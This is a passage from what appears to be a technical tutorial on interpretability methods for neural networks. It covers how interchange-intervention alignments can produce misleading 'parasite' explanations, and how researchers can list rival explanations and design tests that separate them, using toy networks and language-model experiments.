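$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5) \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers A if the three units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. The intervention adds the average difference between A states and B states, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

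| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both changed states get the answer A, so the intervention scores 100%. In the last row, the answer comes from u₁, which is also active for one of the natural A states. In the row above, it comes entirely from u₃, which no natural state activates.

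The damage can also appear only in some contexts, so testing an intervention in one context can't rule it out. In an extended version with a third answer, C, the first changed state still gives A in most contexts. But when a certain context value lies between 0.75 and 1, it gives C, which no natural state would do there.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the alignment to keep swapped states closer to natural ones. For each swap, they average some natural states that already have the intended combination of values and penalize the distance between the swapped state and this average. In the price task, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both had an IIA above 0.99 on held-out classes. The resulting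 alignments also transferred better to a separate set of classes.

The penalty applies to harmless and harmful movement alike, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. It also needs natural examples of every combination, and they had to generate extra inputs to get them for the price task. No price can fail both bounds, so that combination has no natural example. An average of natural states isn't always a safe target. In the network above, the state halfway between the two natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which leaves all three units at 0 and gives the answer B.

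### Parasite features

The false direction in the first small network needed one part with no effect and another that never varied. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a false direction can arise without either. An alignment can join two directions that the network normally uses for unrelated purposes: a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs by some property, and a steering direction, which changes the output when the state moves along it. If the alignment uses the first to push the state along the second, and the network doesn't connect the two, the result is a parasite feature.

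Their main example tests the deliberately absurd explanation that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. This is false, since an English speaker continues both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" with "is". But a language model represents the subject's gender, which it needs for pronouns, and has a direction that controls the number of the verb, so an alignment only has to link the two to make the explanation appear correct.

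A made-up example shows when a linear map can do so. Suppose masculine subjects lie between −5 and −4 along the gender direction, and feminine subjects lie between 4 and 5. Along the verb direction, every state is 3 to 4 units from zero, and the verb is plural above 1 and singular below −1. The map moves the base along the verb direction by k times the difference between source and base along the gender direction.

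- If the genders differ, the difference is at least 8. The push must be able to carry a state from −4 past 1, a distance of 5, so k must be more than 5/8.
- If the genders match, the difference is at most 1. The push must not carry a state from 3 down to 1, a distance of 2, so k must be less than 2.

Any k between 0.625 and 2 will do. In general, let M be the largest distance of any state from zero along the steering direction, T the threshold, and G the smallest gap between a state and the threshold. Let D be the least distance of either group from zero along the discriminative direction, and W the width of the wider group. A suitable k exists whenever

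$$\frac{M+T}{2D} \;<\; \frac{G}{W}$$

This condition does not require the two directions to be related. Sutter and colleagues expect it to hold often, since networks tend to separate inputs by many properties.

With a rotation, we can't choose k freely, because a rotation has to measure and move along the same direction. Their theorem for rotations therefore requires D to be greater than M + T and limits how much each group can vary. In the example, D is 4 and M + T is 5, so the theorem gives no guarantee. If the two genders were more than 5 units from zero, a rotation could link them too.

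They tested this by swapping a single coordinate under two kinds of map. One was a rotation, and the other was a slightly freer map that rotates the state and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, gender had a much stronger effect on the verb with the freer map than with the rotation. The table shows results for the best layer in two other models, on the logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect.

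| Model | Rotation | Freer linear map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.03 | 2.83 |

A score of 2.5 corresponds to a roughly 12-fold increase in the odds of the false explanation's verb. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did at least as well as the freer map, so limiting the search to rotations reduces the risk that the intervention creates the effect it measures, but does not remove it.

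The gender explanation is easy to reject because the model writes "is" after "the woman" when nobody intervenes. Explanations that fit the model's ordinary answers are more likely to mislead. Sutter and colleagues therefore returned to the carry in two-digit addition, where DAS had reached an IIA of at most 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. With the freer map, the swaps succeeded. In one of their examples, the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, so the swap should lower the answer from 91 to 81.

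They then moved the state through the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the answers. Inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. When they fitted the same kind of map to genuine subject-verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own answers.

A more persuasive test kept the carry but changed its supposed effect. The same kind of map could use the carry to raise or lower the sum by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying a one doesn't add 3, for example, so the map would probably have succeeded at adding 10 whether or not the model stores a carry. Its success at adding 10 therefore doesn't support the explanation, though the explanation could still be correct.

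Testing on held-out inputs gives little protection against parasites. In another experiment, the map used a review's topic, food or entertainment, to control whether the model judged the review positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from the fitting, the swap still raised the probability of the intended judgement relative to the other by a factor of 37. The model does distinguish food from entertainment, even with new words, but it does not use that distinction to judge reviews.

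### Four checks on a successful swap

The network that copies x is useful for trying out checks because the right answer is known. The first two rows use the earlier swap from x = 5 into x = 1. The last row comes from setting the base state's component along the direction to zero and running the rest of the network.

| | Faithful direction (h₃) | False direction (between h₁ and h₂) |
|---|---|---|
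| State and output after the swap | (1, 0, 5), output 5 | (3, 2, 1), output 5 |
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 2.83 | 2.45 |
| Output after removing the direction | 0 | 0 |

**Distance from natural states.** The researcher records the states that real inputs with the intended values produce, measures how far each swapped state is from them, and compares this with the usual distance between natural states. In the table, the faithful swap is further from the natural states because it leaves h₁ at the base's value, which does no harm. A large distance is therefore only a reason to look further. Grant and colleagues advise reporting only the divergence that can affect later layers.

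A small distance doesn't show that the network connects the variable to the output, because intervening on a parasite feature can produce a state that the network often reaches on other inputs. The check is also weaker evidence if the alignment was trained to reduce the same distance. As a related precaution, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* limits the size of an edit to what ordinary swaps produce. This prevents extreme edits but doesn't fix any problem that ordinary swaps already have.

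Copying almost anything into a network changes its output a little. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses a matched swap without the variable to separate this general effect from the effect of the variable. The experiments modify a multiple-choice question by adding a sentence that says an expert chose a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The experiments then test whether the model uses this cue again when it explains its answer.

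Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run changed the model's predictions by 0.194. Copying activations from a run in which the expert chose a different option changed the predictions by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on the cue.

Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction to the cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, this direction had a larger effect than random directions of similar geometry, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The random subspaces that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses as a baseline are also easier to beat than subspaces fitted to scrambled labels, because they are not fitted to anything.

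To apply this to an alignment, the researcher shuffles the variable's values among the fitting inputs, refits the same class of map and tests it on the original pairs. The researcher also needs to report the sizes of both sets of edits. In the only model that passed Eftekharizadeh's test, the real direction changed the state about three times as much as the scrambled one, which could by itself explain the difference in their results.

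Passing the scrambling test shows that the effect depends on the variable, but a parasite feature would also pass, because it depends on its variable too. Gender, for example, does separate the inputs, so scrambling it would destroy the alignment. A control task is a better check for parasites because it keeps the variable and changes its consequence, as in the experiment that made a carry add 3.

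Deleting a subspace should hurt performance if the network uses it, but it can also hurt performance when the network doesn't. In the table's example, removing the false direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0, as if the direction were essential. Deletion swaps the value along the direction for zero, so it can activate the same idle pathway as other swaps.

Removing h₁ and h₂ together gives (0, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. The researcher should therefore remove the whole plane that contains the discriminative and steering directions. When Sutter and colleagues did this for the carry, the model's accuracy on additions fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average, so the carry plane was at most slightly useful for addition.

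A large drop would show only that the network depends on something in the plane, not necessarily the proposed variable. A small drop would also be inconclusive, because other parts of a language model can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

The most natural comparison is with an input edited so that it really has the new value. Changing "man" to "woman" leaves the verb at "is", which refutes the gender explanation. For the carry, the researcher can compare the swapped run on 27 + 64 with an ordinary run on 20 + 61. The second sum has the same tens digits and its answer ends in the same digit, but it has no carry, so the answer is 81.

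Comparing all output probabilities is a stricter test than comparing only the top answers. Eftekharizadeh uses a scale on which 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue. The direction in Llama-3.2-3B predicted the cue very accurately but scored 0.0028.

Even when the swapped run gives the same output as the edited input, the two runs may have computed it differently. The parasitic carry, for example, also produces 81. Comparing the states in later layers can help, because a swap that works through an unusual pathway may leave them unlike those of the ordinary run. Some differences will remain in any case, because 20 + 61 contains different digits from the input to the swapped run. The comparison is impossible for combinations that no input can produce.

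## Listing rival explanations and finding tests that separate them

Even if an alignment holds on new inputs and edge cases and works through the network's ordinary pathways, a different explanation may pass the same tests equally well. To find out whether one does, a researcher has to write down the alternatives and look for an intervention on which the explanations predict different outputs.

### What counts as a rival

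A rival explanation may describe a different algorithm, place the same algorithm elsewhere in the network, or use fewer variables and so claim less. Each kind of rival needs its own kind of test, and sometimes the original and the rival are both true.

For the price task, Wu and colleagues considered four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. One checks the price against each bound. Another measures how far the price lies from the middle of the range and compares that distance with half the range's width. The two methods agree on every price, but a swap can separate them. Suppose the base price is $5 in a range from $4 to $6, and the source price is $9 in a range from $4 to $8. If some part of the network holds the result of the lower-bound check, copying that part leaves the answer at "yes", because both prices pass the check. If the same part holds the distance from the middle,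 the swap brings in a distance of $3, which is more than half the base range's width of $2, and the answer becomes "no".

Those two claims contradict each other because they predict different outputs for the same swap. Two explanations can also both be partly right. In the list task, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the model used three mechanisms together, so each account explained only part of the behavior.

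Explanations that place the same algorithm in different parts of the network are often compatible. In the months task, the number of months to add reaches the state at the last token around layer 15. Feucht and colleagues could no longer swap it cleanly after layer 18, where the model combines it with the starting month. An alignment at layer 16 and another at layer 17 would therefore describe the same variable at two points in the computation. They would conflict only if one of them was presented as the variable's only location.

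If two explanations place the same algorithm at different places in the network, they predict the same output for every base and source, so no choice of inputs can separate them. A double intervention can show how the two places are related. The researcher runs the network on the base, sets the earlier place to its value on the source, and resets the later place to its value on the base. If the network returns to its answer for the base, the earlier place affects the output only through the later one. If the answer still follows the source, the earlier place also affects the output by another route.

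An explanation with fewer variables is usually weaker. "The network checks the lower bound" leaves open how the network handles the upper bound, which the two-check algorithm specifies. The weaker explanation is true whenever the stronger one is, so we need to test whether swapping the extra variable gives the outputs that the two-check algorithm predicts. Comparing overall IIA would put the stronger explanation at a disadvantage, because it covers more swaps and so has more ways to fail.

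### Counting every explanation in a small network

In a very small network, a computer can check every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of two to five neurons each. The networks computed logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true.

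They searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they removed neurons and connections in every combination they had the compute to test and kept the circuits that still gave the right answer on all inputs. They then listed every way to read the remaining neurons as logic gates. Starting from algorithms, they wrote down formulas for the function and looked for neurons that behaved as each formula's intermediate variables, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

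One "exclusive or" network with three neurons per hidden layer contained 85 circuits that made no errors, and each had about 536 valid readings on average. For this network they tried only two formulas, and found 159 perfect alignments, with some for each formula. The numbers rose steeply with the size of the network:

| Median number found | 2 neurons per layer | 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
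| Readings of error-free circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect alignments of formulas | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are too low, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network. There were far fewer aligned algorithms than circuits. One set of networks averaged 2.7 perfectly aligned formulas and 52 error-free circuits.

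These totals overstate the problem because they include explanations that hardly differ. Méloux and colleagues list every perfect alignment for one of their networks, in which four of 56 formulas succeeded. One of these formulas is "at least one input is true, and not both", and another is "it is not the case that both are true or neither is". Both use the same neurons, but the neuron that stores "at least one" for the first formula stores "neither" for the second, which is the same fact with true and false exchanged. The two formulas predict the same output for every swap, so no experiment could separate them, and a researcher loses nothing by treating them as one explanation.

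Other pairs of readings in the count differ only in what they predict for states that no input produces. In a circuit from the same network, neuron F is on unless both inputs are true, and neuron G is on only when both are false. A later neuron reads F and G, and is on only when both inputs are true. This neuron may be computing "F is off" or "F and G are both off". The two readings agree on every input, because no input turns F off and G on. Méloux and colleagues checked circuit readings on ordinary inputs, so they counted both. Forcing F off and G on would show which reading is right.

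Spare capacity probably accounts for some of the remaining rivals. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But making a network larger doesn't seem to be enough to remove the problem. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar result for Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, in which circuits with different structures carried out identical functions.

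### Rival neurons in language models

A language model has too many neurons to search completely, but a researcher can completely search a small group of them. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions. One leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and copied in their values from the first-step question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", while copying in values for 12 random neurons never did.

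Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and looked for two with no neurons in common that could each change the answer alone.

| Model | Answers changed by all 12 neurons | Of those, also changed by two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

In 17 of the 28 cases, two people could name completely different sets of neurons as the cause of the change without contradicting each other. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so any subset with enough total effect would change the answer. That looks more like one signal spread over many neurons than like two separate mechanisms. Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. Yavuz identified the subsets by comparing the model's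 scores for the two words, and did not check them by letting the model write an answer.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how little work a separating test can take. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons might hold information about the country in the question, or they might supply a constant signal that the model needs for any question in this format. Both explanations predict that zeroing the neurons will do damage, but only the first predicts damage from replacing their values with those from a question about a different country. That replacement had almost no effect, which favours the constant signal.

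### Testing only where the candidates disagree

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general procedure:

1. List every candidate explanation that fits what the network does on ordinary inputs.
2. Find the cheapest allowed intervention on which two surviving candidates predict different outputs.
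3. Run it on the network, and discard every candidate whose prediction was wrong.
4. Repeat until no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates the survivors.

The test case uses images of three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits of 5 or more count as large, and the rest count as small. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large pointer selects the right one. The correct output is 1 if the selected digit is large and 0 if it is small. In every image the researcher can observe, large digits are red and small digits are green.

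The network has one internal unit for each digit, and the researcher wants to know what each unit records. In the observed images, a unit is 0 for small green digits and 1 for large red ones, but no image contains a small red digit or a large green one. The unit might record the digit's size, determined from its shape, or the colour of its ink. It might also be 1 only for digits that are both large and red, or for digits that are either. With four possibilities for each of three digits, there are 64 candidate explanations.

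The example image has a red 7 as the pointer, a green 2 on the left and a red 9 on the right. Recolouring a digit, or replacing it with a digit of the other size, counts as one change. The table covers two networks, one that uses only shape and one that uses only colour. Both output 1 on the original image.

| Change | Shape-reader | Colour-reader | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 9 becomes green | 1 | 0 | 32 |
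| A red 3 replaces the 9 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| The 7 becomes green | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| A red 3 replaces the 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Each test starts again from the original image and halves the number of candidates, whichever answer the network gives. The remaining four candidates differ only in how the network reads the left digit, which doesn't affect the answer while the pointer selects the right one. The last two tests must therefore redirect the pointer and change the left digit at the same time. A green 7 redirects the pointer for the colour-reader and a red 3 does so for the shape-reader, so the best later tests depend on the earlier answers.

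Six tests identify the right candidate in this example. Five yes-or-no answers have only 32 possible combinations, so no method can guarantee to tell 64 candidates apart with fewer than six. When Khanzadeh and colleagues allowed up to two changes per test, their procedure never needed more than six tests. On average it made 8.6 changes per image in total, compared with 15.1 for tests fixed in advance and 25.9 for tests chosen at random.

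The procedure may stop with several candidates left. Suppose the pointer's unit is 1 for digits that are either large or red. Redirecting the pointer then takes two changes, because the digit must become both small and green. If tests are limited to two changes, none is left for the left digit. Four candidates survive, and they make the same predictions for every test within the limit. The procedure shows that all four predict the network correctly within that limit, but not which one is true.

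Khanzadeh and colleagues also built a version in which each digit's hue can lie anywhere between green (0) and red (1), and the network outputs a probability. They counted two predictions as different if they were more than 0.05 apart. For hue changes adding up to at most 0.5, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, and the certificate covered about 212 interventions. Whenever the true explanation was among the candidates, every certificate held when the researchers checked it against all the allowed interventions. But each certificate applies only to changes around a single image, so explaining the network's behaviour on a whole dataset would require many certificates.

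### What more data from the same source can't settle

In the version with continuous hues, Khanzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on up to 60,000 images in which hue followed size. The classifiers made no errors on held-out images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, they disagreed with the shape-based labels 26% of the time. Hue-based labels disagree with the shape-based labels about as often, so the classifiers had apparently learned to read hue.

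A theorem in the paper shows that this problem doesn't go away with more data. Let $d(P,Q)$ be the share of allowed interventions on which explanations $P$ and $Q$ predict different outputs, and suppose that both fit everything the source can ever show. The researcher reports some explanation $E$. Wherever $P$ and $Q$ differ, $E$ must differ from at least one of them, so $d(E,P)+d(E,Q)$ is at least $d(P,Q)$. It follows that

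$$\max\{d(E,P),\,d(E,Q)\}\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q)$$

In the red and green version, the shape and colour rules disagree on 50% of single changes. Any explanation based only on the observed images is therefore wrong about at least 25% of all single changes for some network that fits those images perfectly. This minimum doesn't depend on the number of images.

Interchange interventions have the same problem if the base and the source both come from the observed images, where size and colour always change together. At least one of the two inputs has to contain a mismatched digit.

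A source that shows even a few mismatches is far more useful. When one digit in ten had a random hue during training, the classifiers' disagreement with shape-based labels fell to about 3% at 60,000 images. The theorem doesn't apply to such a source, because its examples eventually distinguish the two rules.

### When every candidate shares the same mistake

The certificate is valid only if the list of candidates includes the true explanation. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, using networks that bypass the pointer's unit. The unit looks normal in these networks, but it doesn't affect the output, which depends on the pointer through a separate set of layers.

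Every candidate predicts that changing the pointer's unit will redirect the network to the other digit, so the procedure does not select tests of this prediction. It may still change the unit as a step towards testing something else. The output then stays the same, and the procedure wrongly treats this as information about the left digit. In the version with continuous hues, when the researchers allowed interventions on the unit and a total cost of up to 1, 97% of runs ended with a void certificate (one that was false for some allowed intervention).

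Random checks can catch some of these mistakes. After each run, the researchers tried up to 20 allowed interventions at random and compared the results with what the survivors predicted. This refuted 69% of the void certificates. If a share $\rho$ of interventions would expose the mistake, the number of random checks needed to find it with probability $1-\beta$ is about

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho}$$

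If 5% of interventions would expose it, 20 checks succeed about 64% of the time, and 60 checks succeed 95% of the time.

Agreement among the candidate explanations is no evidence that they are right. A researcher comparing three algorithms for addition might find that they all assume the network reads the numbers from the same token, and the tests that separate the algorithms might never check that assumption. It makes sense to reserve some tests for random swaps, including swaps where all the candidates predict the same result.

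### Generating rivals for a large model

Researchers could list every candidate for the digit networks because each digit had its own unit, and that unit could record only four things. They can't do this for language models. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar point out that proposing candidates by hand is laborious, and that it may be impossible for a network whose task people don't understand, such as predicting how proteins fold. Researchers can't obtain Khanzadeh and colleagues' guarantee for such models, but they can still look for rivals systematically.

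Refitting the map from new random seeds measures its stability and can also reveal rivals. If two of the resulting subspaces barely overlap but score equally well on held-out inputs, the researcher has found a rival location. The researcher can also search for rivals more directly by requiring the new subspace to be perpendicular to the old one, so that the two share no directions.

**Other layers and positions.** Running DAS everywhere is slow, but a quick first pass can narrow the search. Chang and colleagues record how swaps at each candidate place change the network's output on a fixed set of input pairs, then match these changes to those the algorithm predicts for each of its variables. On a multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, guiding DAS this way cut the running time by a factor of about 20, with similar accuracy. A search for rival alignments should keep the runners-up as well as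 the best match, especially runners-up at other tokens.

**Other map sizes.** In the months task and similar ones, the largest subspace that Feucht and colleagues tried usually scored best. When that happens, the researcher can't tell from the sweep how many dimensions the variable needs. A smaller subspace with almost the same score supports a more precise claim about where the variable is. The researcher can also swap only the extra dimensions of the larger subspace. If this changes the answer in ways the variable can't explain, those dimensions probably hold something else.

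**Other algorithms.** Rewriting a formula in an equivalent form often gives a real rival, as with the two versions of the logic task that stored different intermediate values. For almost any explanation, another rival is that the aligned part already holds the final answer. The researcher should also ask a sceptic, preferably someone who expects the favoured explanation to fail, for the strongest alternative they can think of. The sceptic might say that the model repeats the most recent pronoun in a task about pronouns, or propose Yavuz's constant signal for a task about capitals.

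A computer can suggest algorithms too. Saulus and colleagues propose a method that learns a small causal model from the measurements. It assumes that many neurons share the same causes and effects, so a few hidden factors can summarize the connections between them. They tested it on simulated systems with known answers and examined what it learned from one network that does arithmetic. The method could supply candidates that no expert would have thought of, which would need the same tests as any others.

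Every rival deserves the same search effort as the favoured explanation, since a wider search raises the best score by chance.

### Two ways to count months

In the months task, Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, so a natural explanation of how it answers "six months after August" is that it moves six steps around the circle to February. A strong rival explanation is that the model does ordinary addition, adding 6 to 8 (August is the eighth month) to get 14, which a later layer converts to February.

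These algorithms give the same answer to every question about months, including after swaps between such questions. The model should answer "February" whether the swapped part holds "February" or "14". A researcher could run any number of these swaps, with new prompts and new wording, without learning which algorithm is right.

To separate the two explanations, Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the model's internal state that holds the result of "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt. If the model had moved around a circle of months, there would be no 14 to copy. If it had added 8 and 6, the answer to the addition prompt should become 14. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and it never answered with a month. Questions whose answer is September also led to different numbers when the sum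 was 9 than when it was 21, although 9 and 21 are the same point on a circle of 12.

The reverse swap also worked. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to produce "February", with accuracy close to the model's normal level on such questions. For every cyclic task tested, including weekdays and hours, the best layer converted the sum correctly at least 40% of the time.

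Those success rates mean something else could be happening in the remaining cases. But the circle explanation gives no reason to expect a 14 at all, so even 60% is strong evidence against it as the main explanation. The timing is also evidence against it. The resulting month was already beginning to emerge by layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for it at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

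### Comparing rivals when none is perfect

In the digit networks, one wrong prediction was enough to eliminate a candidate. That rule is too strict for a language model, where even a good explanation fails on some swaps. An explanation with an IIA of 0.93 would pass all of 20 independent tests only about 23% of the time, so the rule would soon eliminate every candidate. Instead, the researcher can compare how often each rival is right on the pairs where their predictions differ.

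Finding those pairs takes little computing because the candidate algorithms are tiny programs. A computer can run all of them on millions of base and source pairs before the language model processes any, and the researcher keeps the pairs on which the candidates disagree. In the best pairs, each rival predicts a different output, and none predicts the answer given without a swap. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built their pairs for the list task this way.

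Selecting pairs in this way makes real differences much easier to see. Suppose two algorithms make claims about the same swap and predict the same output on 90% of random pairs. On those pairs, either both are right or both are wrong. If their overall scores are 0.92 and 0.89, the whole difference comes from the other 10% of pairs, where their scores differ by 30 percentage points. The paired comparison described earlier can then show whether a difference of that size could be due to chance.

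If both rivals score low on these pairs, say 35% and 30%, the network often does something that neither predicts, and its actual outputs are the best clue to the missing explanation. If both do well everywhere and the researcher can't construct a pair that separates them, how much the choice between them matters depends on what the explanation is for.

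## What to conclude when several explanations pass every test

Explanations that pass every test may be the same explanation written in different ways, in which case the researcher can report any of them. If they differ in substance, the researcher has to say so and decide how much to claim.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Circuits are hard to compare by eye because each one is a list of hundreds or thousands of connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different connections perform different computations. In its main task, a language model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The correct next word is the sixth.

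The researchers kept this task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a fifth condition that mixed the bands in their natural proportions. They made three datasets for each condition and searched for a circuit on each dataset in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The search dropped every connection whose removal barely changed the model's output, and it produced 75 circuits.

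The circuits looked specialized. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits for the same band and 0.366 between circuits for different bands. The gap was small, but its confidence interval excluded zero in all five models. In the four larger models, rarer words also gave larger circuits.

The researchers tested whether the differences mattered by starting with the connections that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the connections found for only one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

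| Pythia model | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands | Gain from random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.2 points | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| 160 million | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| 410 million | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.4 billion | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 |

Connections found only for rare words helped almost as much with common words as with rare ones. The small advantage on the frequency band where the connections were found was statistically significant, but it disappeared when the researchers set the removed connections to zero instead of filling them with values from other inputs. The disappearance is only weak evidence against a real advantage, because zeroing left the three largest models close to chance, with almost no gain to compare.

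A test like this is useful only if it can also detect real specialization. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant that the network should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant that it should answer from a memorized table. The researchers first confirmed that six networks used different components for the two rules. In those networks, the connections found for one rule did not help with the other.

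The researchers also copied the whole internal state at the last token from one prompt to another, both within and across bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time in both cases. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because they report the layer where the swap worked best, which in two of those models was the last layer. By then the state probably held the answer, so the swap would work however the network had computed it.

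The complete circuits were not fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the circuits for common words being smaller. The evidence therefore best supports the narrow conclusion that the extra connections are not specialized for the band where the search found them. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement also supported this conclusion, as gains on other bands were 94% to 99% as large as those on the same band.

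How strictly a circuit is tested also matters. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each component in the shared core, instead of only the selected ones, the core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. A test that lenient would make many different circuits look equivalent.

These results fit two explanations. The model may have one mechanism with many nearly interchangeable connections, from which the search picks somewhat arbitrarily. Or it may have several independent pathways that each perform the whole task. Telling these apart would require disabling several of the circuits, separately and together.

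### When two algorithms count as the same

To compare algorithms, we need to define when two are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For example, a network can add three numbers by storing x + y without storing y + z. Adding x + y first and adding y + z first are therefore different interpretations, although they always give the same total.

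The definition works only at a fixed level of description, meaning a fixed choice of variables. Without one, somebody could describe both adders as "three numbers go in and their sum comes out", and the adders would count as equivalent. So would any two networks that give the same answers. The paper proves this, and also proves that for any two such networks, both interpretations are true of a larger network that runs them side by side and averages their outputs. So the researcher has to say which intermediate variables count before asking whether two surviving explanations are equivalent.

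Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so the paper estimates equivalence from a sample:

1. Make variants of two networks by altering parts that don't affect the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's internal states into another's.
3. Check whether variants of the same network are closer to each other than to the other network.
4. Give a score of 1 if this happens half the time, as it would by chance, and 0 if it always happens.

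The researchers tried this on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates. With 100 networks for each algorithm, the average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding ones. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored much higher. The measure can therefore detect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

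On the mango task, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This pattern was expected, because earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. But the families were also trained on different data, which could make their internal states differ even if they used the same algorithm. Two of the Pythia models also resembled particular GPT-2 models more than expected, and the researchers don't know why.

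The theory shows when similar internal states are informative. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two interpretations, the distance between them satisfies

$$d(A_1,A_2)\;\le\;\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+\text{error terms}$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the difference between the two networks' internal states, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ from one another. A vague interpretation has implementations that differ widely, so its $\kappa$ is large. We can then learn little from the bound about whether the two networks' interpretations match, even if their internal states are nearly identical.

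The method compares two networks, but a researcher with several surviving explanations usually has only one network. The researcher could still use the definition by building a small network from each surviving algorithm, as in the list task, and checking whether the other explanations fit it. If an explanation fails on a network built from its rival, the two explanations are not equivalent.

### Relabelling inside a block

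Survivors can also differ in how they describe the same part of the internal state. Suppose DAS finds the same plane for a city's country in two runs, but with different axes. If the columns of $R$ are the first pair of axes, the second pair is $RQ$, where $Q$ rotates or reflects the plane. The swap formula uses only the product of $R$ with its transpose, and

$$(RQ)(RQ)^{\top} = R\,QQ^{\top}R^{\top} = RR^{\top}$$

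Every swap is therefore identical, and there is nothing to choose between the two alignments.

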